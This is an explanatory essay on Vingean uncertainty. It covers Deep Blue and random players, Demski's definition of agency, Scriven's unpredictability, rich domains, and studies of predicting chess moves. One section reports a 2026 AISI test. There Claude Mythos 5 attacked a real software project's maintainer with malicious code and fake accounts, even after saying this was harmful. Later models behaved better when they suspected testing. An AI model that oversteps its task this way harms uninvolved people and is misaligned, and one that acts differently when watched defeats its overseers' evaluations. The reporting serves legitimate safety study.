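She also learns about the moves Deep Blue rejected. Arbital notes that Deep Blue plays the move with the highest estimated value, so it must have rated this one above the move she expected. Either the surprising move is better than she thought or the expected one is worse. When the surprising move seemed so poor, her underestimate of it usually explains more of the difference.

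The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.001. If Deep Blue would play such a move 5% of the time when the move is bad, the same surprise raises the chance that the move is good to only 53%. The observer therefore needs a good reason to trust the agent before the surprise, because afterwards an error and a brilliant idea may look the same.

Kasparov may have made this mistake himself. Near the end of the first game in 1997, Deep Blue made a move that puzzled him. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, he took it for a deeper strategy, but one of Deep Blue's designers later said that a glitch had stopped the program from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. On that account, Deep Blue chose this move as RandomBlue would. Kasparov won the game, but the writer Nate Silver has argued that the move badly shook his confidence.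 Andy Boyd, writing for the University of Houston, says that nobody will ever fully know how it affected Kasparov's play.

### Knowing the rules but not what follows from them

Both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules determine which moves lose. A reasoner with logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know everything that follows from what one knows, would see at once which two of the 20 moves to avoid. If it also knew Deep Blue's program, it would assign 100% probability to the move Deep Blue was about to make, and a RandomBlue built from that forecast would play exactly like Deep Blue.

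Real forecasters fall between these extremes. A forecaster who is better at chess puts less probability on losing moves, so the RandomBlue built from her forecasts plays closer to Deep Blue's level. But as long as she can't work out all the consequences of the rules, she can believe something about the whole game that her move-by-move probabilities don't reflect.

The same point appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The entry *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses Stockfish 17 as its example instead of Deep Blue. It describes the set of all possible chess games as a vast logical structure that the rules determine but no player fully knows, not even Stockfish. A stronger player knows more truths about this structure.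 When such a player makes a surprising move, the observer learns a new fact about what follows from rules she already knew, and she updates her forecast of the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the pattern from chess to an AI that acts in the world, as part of their argument that such an AI would defeat humanity. They write that the smarter the AI is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. The chess example supports this only where an observer knows the same three things as the airport passenger.

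According to Arbital, the forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue can differ only because the forecaster lacks logical omniscience. This is true of chess, but in other domains ordinary ignorance is enough. Suppose a friend who knows the way is driving a passenger to the airport. The road has ten forks, each with one right branch and one wrong one, and nobody can turn back. The passenger has no map and gives each branch a 50% chance of being taken. Reasoning can't improve on that, because the passenger can't deduce the street plan from what they know. A driver who tossed a coin at each fork would match these probabilities exactly but would reach the airport on average once in 1,024 trips, while the friend gets there nearly every time.

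### Demski's definition

In *Vingean Agency*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski uses the same pattern to explain what it means to see something as an agent. He describes Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can't predict what Alice will do, but he expects it to work at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If he knows that Alice wants cheese and she turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately, because he has no reason to think she is wrong about anything.

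Demski calls this Vingean agency, and it depends on the observer. If Bob comes to understand the world better than Alice does, he can predict her moves directly and no longer needs to think about her goal. Demski says ants have very little of this agency for him, since he understands how they find the food in his house. He still usually thinks of them as finding the food, because that takes less effort than working through how.

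In 2023 he proposed a formal version based on what he calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's belief if she would adopt it on learning that he holds it. Suppose Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Alice hasn't. Alice starts at 50% for heads, but if she learns that Bob is 99% sure of heads, she becomes 99% sure too. In symbols, P_A(X | P_B(X) = *p*) = *p*, where P_A and P_B are Alice's and Bob's probabilities and X is the claim that the coin shows heads.

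Endorsing a choice works in the same way. Let A be the set of options and let *a* be the one the agent picks. The observer asks what she would choose from A if she had the agent's goal and knew that the agent had picked *a*. She sees the agent as pursuing that goal if her answer is always *a*:

C(A | the agent chose *a*) = *a*.

Here C stands for the observer's own way of choosing. She doesn't have to share the agent's goal, so Deep Blue's opponent can apply the test by asking what she would play on Deep Blue's side of the board.

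The numbers from the Bayes calculation show how the test separates the two players. Suppose the forecaster thinks her favourite move is 60% likely to be good and the surprising move 10%. If Deep Blue plays the surprising move, she raises her estimate for it to 98% and would play it herself in Deep Blue's place. If RandomBlue plays it, her estimate stays at 10% and she would still choose her favourite. So she sees Deep Blue as trying to win, and RandomBlue only as a source of random moves. Taken strictly, though, the definition makes Deep Blue fail the test if there is even one possible move that she would overrule.

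Demski's test uses the observer's beliefs as they are, to avoid a difficulty in an earlier measure of Yudkowsky's. *Optimization* proposes measuring an agent's power by how rarely a random choice would do as well by the agent's own standards. An outcome in the best millionth of possible outcomes counts as about 20 bits. To measure the friend who drives to the airport, the passenger needs to know where random turns would lead. He can't get this from his actual beliefs, because he expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. He would have to forget that the friend is steering towards the airport and keep everything else he believes, and he can only do that if he has already identified the friend as an agent.

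Demski's definition gives only a yes or a no, so he added a way to compare agents. If Alice endorses both Bob and Carol, and would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice but would not always follow Bob after hearing Carol's, then she trusts Carol more. Demski expected these comparisons to form a consistent order, though he hadn't checked, and a reader found a counterexample with three advisers on a hidden coin. One is right 75% of the time, another 99%, and the third says nothing about the coin but signals whenever the 99% adviser is wrong. Alice trusts the 99% adviser over the 75% one, and the 75% one over the signaller, but she would not always follow the 99% adviser after hearing from the signaller.

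Another reader objected that children are clearly agents, even though adults do almost everything more competently. Demski answered that children pass his test because they surprise him often enough in pursuing their own goals. For other cases, he suggested judging from the viewpoint of an observer who knows less or has less time to think. This makes the definition apply much more widely, but whether something counts as an agent then depends on the choice of observer.

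### Pinballs and thermostats

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected to the airport example by comparing it to pinball. Nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Gravity brings the ball there, and the reader doubted that this makes gravity intelligent.

The best reply in the discussion that followed uses pachinko, a Japanese game in which a ball falls through rows of pins. Suppose the ball passes ten rows and is equally likely to go left or right at each. All 1,024 possible paths end at the bottom. Someone who knows the odds at each pin can prove that the ball will get there without assuming that it is trying to. The result would be the same if a machine chose left or right at random with the same odds. In chess, the RandomBlue example shows that a forecaster has to know that Deep Blue is choosing its moves in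 order to win, as well as the odds for each move.

The pinball and the friend also respond differently to an obstacle. If someone covers the hole, the pinball comes to rest against the cover. It never rolls uphill in order to roll further down later. A friend who finds the road closed will turn round, and may drive away from the airport for a while to reach it by another route.

The pinball example shows that an unpredictable path to a predictable end isn't by itself evidence of an agent. The observer is confident of the end because of the machine's shape, not because anything inside it is competent, so this isn't a case of Vingean uncertainty.

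A second reader raised the harder case of a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The reader thought the examples of Kasparov and the driver showed nothing more than this. In each case, the action depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee, and the system picks whatever action brings about the result. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since engineers design control systems to behave this way.

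Unlike the pinball, the thermostat passes the RandomBlue test. Suppose its owner expects the heating to be on 40% of the time and replaces the thermostat with a switch that runs the heating at random 40% of the time. The room will be too warm on mild days and too cold on frosty ones. As with Deep Blue, the probabilities leave out how the action depends on the circumstances, and that dependence kept the result steady.

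The objection is right that one can be surer of a result than of the actions behind it even when no great intelligence is involved. But this doesn't undermine the forecasts themselves. The same reader was willing to predict from Kasparov's record that he would beat ordinary masters.

Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict for a different reason than the thermostat's switching. The thermostat's owner lacks information. The rule is to heat the room when it falls below 20°C, so with a thermometer she could predict every switch. The airport example is closer to the thermostat than to chess, because a passenger with a map and a traffic report could predict most of the friend's turns. A club player who sees the board and knows the rules has all the information about the game that Deep Blue has, but still can't predict its next move.

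## Telling superior skill from chance, chaos and opacity

A club player can't predict Deep Blue's next move because Deep Blue is better at chess. Many other things are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to skill, and an observer who mistakes their unpredictability for a sign of skill will expect good results without grounds.

### Other reasons why predictions fail

Chance is the simplest. Nothing that an observer can find out beforehand tells her which face of a fair die will land upwards. Each face has a probability of 1/6, and no forecaster can do better. (Strictly, someone who measured the throw precisely enough could calculate the result. Radioactive decay is a purer example, at least on the usual understanding of quantum theory.)

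A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small errors in measuring its current state grow quickly. Weather is the standard example. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

A system is opaque if an observer can inspect its whole mechanism without understanding it, and an opaque system can be strong or weak. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file can read them all and run the network to get its move, but reading them doesn't explain the choice. Before training, the parameters were random and just as hard to interpret, but the network would have played terribly.

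Some questions about programs are undecidable, which means that no single program can answer them correctly in every case. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem shows that every question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "checkmate". We could then find out whether another program ever stops by removing its printing commands, adding a last line that prints "checkmate", and running the checker on the result. The checker can't exist, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

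The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still settle such questions for particular ones. It doesn't explain why Deep Blue was hard to predict. Deep Blue always moved within its time limit, so running a copy would have shown its move.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a related obstacle, which he called computational irreducibility. His best-known example, Rule 30, produces each row of black and white cells from the row before. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram argued that nobody can work out a distant row much faster than by going through all the rows before it. If he is right, greater intelligence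 would not let anyone skip much of that work, even though the program is tiny and has no goal.

Finally, an agent's strategy can be unfamiliar but weak. A chess beginner who moves his king into the middle of the board will surprise a grandmaster but lose the game. According to Arbital, an AI might similarly surprise people while being less competent than they are, because it searches among options that they find hard to think about. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising behavior by AI programs may be of this kind.

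### Three tests

Three questions help to separate superior skill from these other causes:

1. Would an observer who was more competent in the domain predict the agent better?
2. Does a surprising move raise or lower the agent's expected success?
3. Do the results concentrate on a goal while the moves vary?

An observer who already trusts an agent can get the second question wrong, as Kasparov may have done with Deep Blue's random move. A fairer method is for the observer to record, before each move, how likely she thinks each possible move is and how many points she expects the agent to score. She can then look at the games in which the agent made a move she had thought very unlikely. If it averaged 0.8 points in those games where she had expected 0.6, and beat her forecasts by less after ordinary moves, then its surprising moves were a sign that it would do better than she had forecast.

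The third question also needs care because a result can be predictable without anyone aiming at it, as with the pinball. The sum of 1,000 rolls of a die will fall between about 3,394 and 3,606 in 95% of trials. But if the first 500 rolls come to 1,650, which is 100 below average, the expected final total drops to 3,400, because the remaining rolls don't make up the shortfall. So the observer should check whether the agent changes its moves to correct for a setback. Arbital adds that the past results should have a compact description, such as "White wins", before anyone treats them as a goal.

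| Source of unpredictability | Does greater competence help the observer? | Effect of a surprise on expected success | Do results concentrate on a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's skill | Yes | Raises it | Yes |
| Fair die | No | None, as there is no goal | No |
| Weather | Yes, but only for a limited time ahead | None, as there is no goal | No |
| Opaque network | Only if the network is skilled | Raises it only if the network is skilled | Only if the network is skilled |
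| Rule 30 | No, apart from faster calculation | None, as there is no goal | No |
| Unfamiliar but weak player | Not necessarily, as the observer is already stronger | Lowers it | Rarely |

Behavior can be hard to predict for several reasons at once. A trained chess network, for example, is both opaque and skilled. Results can also concentrate on a goal without much skill, as when a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. The answers are therefore most useful together.

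### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. The matcher wins a penny if the coins agree, and the evader wins a penny if they differ. Suppose the evader shows heads with probability *p*. A matcher who knows *p* can win with probability *p* by showing heads, or 1 − *p* by showing tails, and will choose whichever is larger. The evader does best to make the two equal, with *p* = 1/2. The safest strategy for either player is to toss the coin.

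An expert who plays this way fails all three tests. Nobody can predict the expert's choice more than half the time, neither choice is more surprising than the other, and the expert wins only half the rounds. The expert's play looks like chance because the expert has chosen to play at random. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, which covers only domains where perfect play is out of reach. In matching pennies, even a child can play as safely as an expert by flipping a coin.

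We can tell skill from chance more easily when the opponent has habits. People who try to choose at random tend to switch between heads and tails too often. If an evader switches 60% of the time, a matcher who always bets on a switch will win 60% of the rounds and gain an average of 0.2 pennies a round, while a matcher who tosses a coin will average no gain. But anyone who has noticed the evader's habit, including the evader, can then predict the successful matcher's bets.

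In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) points out that a person choosing at random from *n* options leaves a predictor with a 1/*n* chance of being right. Adding options therefore makes the person harder to predict, even if they plan no better. In his Cold War example, the United States can concentrate its missile defences around one city, where they would stop an attack 75% of the time. If the Soviet Union chooses at random between New York and Los Angeles, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five cities to choose from, the figure falls to 15%.

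### An agent that does the opposite

Scriven thought that some choices were unpredictable in a stronger sense. He called a person contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more to them than the difference in value between their best and worst options. Such a person will give up the best option to prove a prediction wrong.

A prediction can change a person's behavior even if nobody announces it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully, and so may prove the agent wrong.

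Scriven's proof assumes that the chooser is contrapredictive, has all the predictor's information, and can work out what that information implies before choosing. Suppose the information implies that the chooser will pick option A. The chooser works this out too and picks something else, so the prediction is false. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the chooser can reconstruct it.

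If the chooser always does the opposite of what is predicted, a third person who knows the prediction can name the choice when there are two options. With ten options, she knows only which one the chooser will avoid. Scriven adds that the chooser may want to defy the third person as well, and that someone with *n* options can prove up to *n* − 1 predictors wrong at once.

Defying a known prediction takes almost no intelligence. A two-line program can read "left" or "right" from a file and print the other word. Nobody can write a correct prediction of its output in that file, even though the program can do nothing else. A predictor can still forecast the output correctly by keeping the forecast somewhere the program can't read it.

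Scriven's chooser has a harder task than this program, because it has to work out the prediction for itself. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson argued that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, including the chooser's own calculations, while the chooser has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

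A predictor and the chooser she is trying to predict may not both be able to finish their calculations. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other takes. If the chooser takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but then the chooser needs 1,002, and so on, so they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction can succeed. If she can't finish, she has to guess, and her failure shows only that she lacked computing power.

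Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, some chooser could escape prediction. They deny Scriven's conclusion that a single chooser could escape every possible predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't save the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might then go on calculating forever.

Their reply makes Scriven's case resemble Vinge's Principle more closely. When neither side can see the other's conclusion, success depends on who can calculate more, so a predictor may fail because she can calculate less than the agent. When the agent reads the forecast, even a very stupid agent can defeat a very good predictor. The predictor can tell the two situations apart by hiding her forecasts and checking whether they become more accurate.

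The three tests give a mixed result for the two-line program. A more competent predictor does no better if the program can read her forecast too. The results do concentrate on a goal, since every forecast in the file turns out false. The program is perfectly competent at defying forecasts, but that isn't evidence of skill at chess or anything else.

### Inconsistent errors in language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are opaque, and they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the models' error comes from this variation. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme. The title refers to a hypothesis that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, so that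 their failures don't serve any one goal.

The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its errors are inconsistent.

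Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that answers B all 30 times has an incoherence of 0. Another model answers A 27 times and B three times. Using squared error, one of the measures in the study, its bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its incoherence is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. The second model is far more accurate, but variance makes up a much larger share of its error.

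Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

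The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models also made fewer errors overall. Incoherence rose with size on the hardest questions because bias fell faster than variance, so the rise doesn't mean that larger models were more erratic in absolute terms.

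The incoherent part of the error looks like chance. A scientist who knows every right answer still can't predict which of 30 attempts will go wrong. Departures from the model's average answer also add to its error overall, whereas Deep Blue's moves that surprise a club player are usually good. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for a model acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

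The software tasks fit the third test best, because the researchers recorded which checks the finished code passed and ignored how the model had written it. Two different programs that both worked would add nothing to the variance, just as two different wins by Deep Blue are the same result. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied. Such variation is weaker evidence of incoherence, since two answers can differ in detail and still reach the same decision.

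Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models trained towards a badly chosen objective, whose errors they expect to become mostly systematic as the models improve. They believe their own tasks had little of this problem. They tested models from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

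### The AISI incident

In an incident in July 2026, a newer model behaved much more consistently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

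In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four such additions, the model said more often than not, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it attacked as often as before, and with 16 additions it still attacked in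 every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Chance may help explain why only nine of the original 43 runs went wrong, but it can't explain why the model attacked every time in the simulation with 16 additions. Superior skill is also a poor explanation. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, so the surprising attack was no reason to expect the model to succeed at its task. And an observer with greater hacking skill could not have used it to predict that the model would attack a person it said was real when asked.

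The unpredictability came mainly from opacity. The researchers could read the model's full reasoning, but they had to run experiments to learn how poorly its answers about harm predicted what it would do. Once they knew this, they could easily predict the attack under the same conditions.

In the "hot mess" study's terms, this behaviour was closer to bias than to variance. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's clearly invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. They suspect that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, but they call their evidence for this cause fairly indirect.

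They also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. These results may not mean that the newer models are safer, because they far more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can make its testers' forecasts wrong without being more competent than they are, much as the two-line program makes any forecast it can read wrong.

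## How the domain and the size of the gap affect predictability

How hard it is to predict a more skilled agent depends on the domain and on how far the agent's skill exceeds the observer's. A careful adult can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a supercomputer, but would almost certainly lose every game of chess.

### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

A domain is rich if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, or to rule out with confidence that an agent can reach some goal. Whether a domain is rich depends on the observer. A small child who is still learning noughts and crosses can do neither, so the game is rich for that child.

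An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. Deep Blue is uncontainable at chess for a club player. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it beforehand. The same agent may be strongly uncontainable in one domain and easy to contain in another, such as noughts and crosses.

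### From noughts and crosses to Go

| Domain | Possible positions | What people know about perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | An adult can play perfectly from memory |
| Draughts | About 5 × 10^20 | It leads to a draw, and a program can play without losing |
| Chess | Roughly 5 × 10^44 | Complete tables cover only endings with up to seven pieces |
| Go | About 2 × 10^170 | Solutions cover only small boards |
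| The open world | Nobody can list them | Very little |

The number of positions is only a rough guide to how rich a domain is. Draughts has far too many positions for anyone to remember, but Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved it in 2007. They proved that neither side can force a win from the start, and their program, Chinook, can always get at least a draw.

An unaided person still can't work out every move Chinook will make. But the proof shows that no opponent, however intelligent, can beat Chinook under the rules of draughts, and we can know this without predicting any move by either side.

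Nobody has a proof like this for chess or for Go on a full-sized board. But the rules of chess do allow smaller guarantees. A beginner can be sure that a player with only a king left can't give checkmate, even if that player is Deep Blue.

### Why a real game may not be closed

These guarantees cover only what happens on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a real game of chess, such as bribing the referees, drugging the opponent, switching the pieces when the opponent isn't looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A bribed referee could award the game to a player with a lone king, even though that player can't give checkmate.

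Machines have sometimes gone outside the domain their makers intended. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was meant to arrange transistors into a circuit that produced a regular signal. It instead produced a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. In the AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and attacked a real software project.

However, a physically possible action isn't always available to an agent. Deep Blue's program searched only legal chess moves, so getting better at chess would never have led it to bribe a referee. Arbital gives a similar example, in which throwing a pebble on Earth very slightly changes the pull of gravity on the Moon, but it is hard to see how any agent could use this to control something there. To judge whether a domain is closed, we therefore need to know what the agent can search for and act on, as well as what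 surrounds it.

Arbital nevertheless recommends giving every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as simple as reporting whether mathematical statements have proofs. Arbital offers no calculation for this figure, so it is better read as a precautionary rule than as an estimate.

### The air conditioner

Arbital explains strong uncontainability with an example about cooling a house. Someone in the 11th century could understand a plan to bring cool water from the river and run it over surfaces in the house, but if a visitor from the 21st century showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a solution.

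An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The gas gives off this heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid then expands back into a gas, which makes it very cold, and absorbs heat from the room before returning to the compressor. A person who didn't know how pressure affects temperature would have no reason to expect cold air from this machine, even with a complete blueprint.

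A club player may also fail to recognise one of Deep Blue's moves as good, but with enough time could work out from the rules why it is strong. The 11th-century observer would have to learn new facts about nature and could not work them out just by thinking for longer.

Vingean uncertainty is possible without these facts, since an observer with good reason to trust the visitor's skill could still forecast a cool house. But an observer who concluded that the visitor would fail because there was no river nearby would be wrong. Missing facts therefore weaken forecasts of what an agent can't do more than they weaken forecasts of what it will achieve.

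### Are there still facts we lack?

Yampolskiy reproduces the usual arguments for and against the idea that a very capable AI would be strongly uncontainable. One argument in favour is that we understand some domains only partly. Human psychology, for example, is very complicated, and newly discovered ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. An agent that understood it better might persuade someone by a method we would not have expected to work.

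Another argument is historical. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated how people in the 20th would solve many of their problems, even though both had the same kind of brain. We have no obvious reason to think we are the first generation to have found all the true laws of nature.

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, adds two arguments from biology. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so natural selection should favour only as much intelligence as survival requires. If a complete science needs mental abilities that didn't help our ancestors survive, we probably don't have them.

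Wolpert also argues statistically that because every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, we should expect humans to lack them too. He suggests a calculation like Laplace's rule of succession. Under that rule, if *n* cases out of *n* have fitted a pattern, the chance that the next one will fit is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a billion species have fitted the pattern, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion.

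Wolpert calls this calculation crude. It would have given equally poor odds of humans discovering quantum mechanics, which no other species had done either. His argument from natural selection has a similar problem because, as he later stresses, humans have already developed mathematics far beyond what survival on the savanna required. Both arguments make it plausible that our understanding has limits, but we can't tell from them where those limits are or whether an AI could get past them.

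By contrast, we understand some domains very well. Yampolskiy's example is that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Thermodynamics similarly limits air conditioners. A machine that moves heat from a room at 20°C to outdoor air at 35°C can move at most about 19.5 units of heat for each unit of energy it uses. This limit applies to every such machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

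The wording of such limits matters. A 19th-century chemist would have been right to say that no chemical reaction would ever turn lead into gold, but wrong to say that nobody would ever do it, because physicists have since turned lead into tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators.

The Fermi paradox provides a weaker argument against strong uncontainability. It is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, civilisations could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence that even the most capable agents can't travel faster than light. But there may be no other civilisations, or they may not want to travel, and the argument applies only to powers whose effects we would notice from Earth.

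The arguments apply to different things, so it makes sense to judge each domain separately. New theories have usually agreed with old ones wherever people had tested the old ones carefully. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gives almost the same result for a falling apple as Newton's. History therefore gives us more reason to expect smarter agents to find new options than to break well-tested limits. We can be very confident that an AI won't build a perpetual motion machine, but much less confident that it won't find a new way to manipulate its guards.

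### Measuring agreement and surprise

In games, researchers can measure how well players of different strengths predict each other. The simplest measure is how often a player makes the move an engine ranks first. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3* also describe looser measures. One counts any move the engine rates equal to its first choice, and another counts any of the engine's top three.

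Yudkowsky's best guess at Kasparov's next move was the best move Yudkowsky could find. If a player always guesses this way, she predicts an engine's moves correctly as often as someone using the engine's first choice would predict hers.

Forecasters can also give probabilities, which allow a finer measure of their surprise. If a forecaster gave a move probability *p*, the move's surprisal is −log2 *p* bits. A move she thought 50% likely has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one she thought 5% likely has 4.3 bits.

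White has 20 possible first moves in chess, so a forecaster who considers them equally likely always has a surprisal of 4.32 bits. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports the average surprisal for a forecaster who knows how often players choose each move. For 135 recorded games from before 1800, it is 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn. For top players at the end of the 20th century, it is 1.87 bits.

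Surprisal doesn't show whether a move was good. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The earlier example of a bad-looking move shows the difference. The forecaster gave the move a probability of 5.1%, so its surprisal is 4.3 bits whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue plays it. When Deep Blue plays it, her estimate that the move is good rises from 10% to 98%, a Bayesian surprise of

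0.98 × log2(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × log2(0.02/0.90) ≈ 3.1 bits.

When RandomBlue plays it, her estimate stays at 10%, and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

### How often players choose the engine's move

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared tournament players' moves with those of Rybka 3, then the strongest chess engine. They chose games between players with nearly the same rating, and left out each game's first eight turns, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Each group of players provided at least 5,000 moves.

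They limited how far ahead Rybka searched so they could analyse more than 6,000 games. At this setting its rating was probably about 2650 to 2700, close to that of the best players in the study. The table shows some of their results for 2006–2009, with the gap measured from 2675.

| Players' rating | Approximate gap to the engine | Moves that matched the engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1,075 points | 42.9% |
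| 1900 | 775 points | 45.0% |
| 2200 | 475 points | 48.3% |
| 2500 | 175 points | 53.1% |
| 2700 | None | 56.3% |

Stronger players chose the engine's top move only modestly more often. Players rated 1600 chose it 43% of the time, though a player at that level would score about one point in 500 games against one rated 2675. Even players as strong as the engine chose it only 56% of the time.

Much of the agreement between human players' moves and chess engines' moves comes from positions with one obvious move. Regan (2026) explains in *Chess Research and Public Interests* that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives. He calls a move forced if choosing the next-best one would be catastrophic. A high rate of agreement in a game with many forced moves is therefore poor evidence that a player cheated by using an engine, or that a player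 can predict an engine's moves in difficult positions.

Ties between good moves lower the rate of agreement. Regan and Haworth expect each of five equally good moves to have a probability of about 20%.

### Predicting human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* shows that being stronger at chess is not enough to predict a weaker player's moves accurately. The researchers tested chess engines on Lichess games between players rated 1100 to 1900, using about 500,000 positions for each 100-point rating band. Stockfish's first choice matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves, depending on the players' rating and how far ahead Stockfish searched. Leela matched up to 46%.

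Of the Stockfish versions tested, the strongest best predicted human players' moves at almost every skill level, even for weak players. Knowing the good moves helps because people often find them, but it doesn't show which mistakes people will make when they don't.

The researchers then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves instead of finding the best ones. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band and was most accurate for players near that level. The highest accuracy was 52.9%. Letting a Maia network search ahead, which makes an engine stronger, made its predictions less accurate.

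*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original Maia's nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how a researcher can keep the position and network the same and change only the rating the network imitates. Monroe and colleagues compared several programs on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia networks predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, an earlier program called Allie predicted 55.9%, and their own program, Maia-3, predicted 57.1%. *Matilda* (June 2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves.

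Some of this progress came from information other than the current position. Maia-3 became much more accurate when it also received the seven previous positions, probably because they give clues about a player's plans. Information about a player's personal style also helps. According to *Matilda*, further training a Maia network on at least 5,000 of one person's games made it four or five percentage points more accurate at predicting that person's moves.

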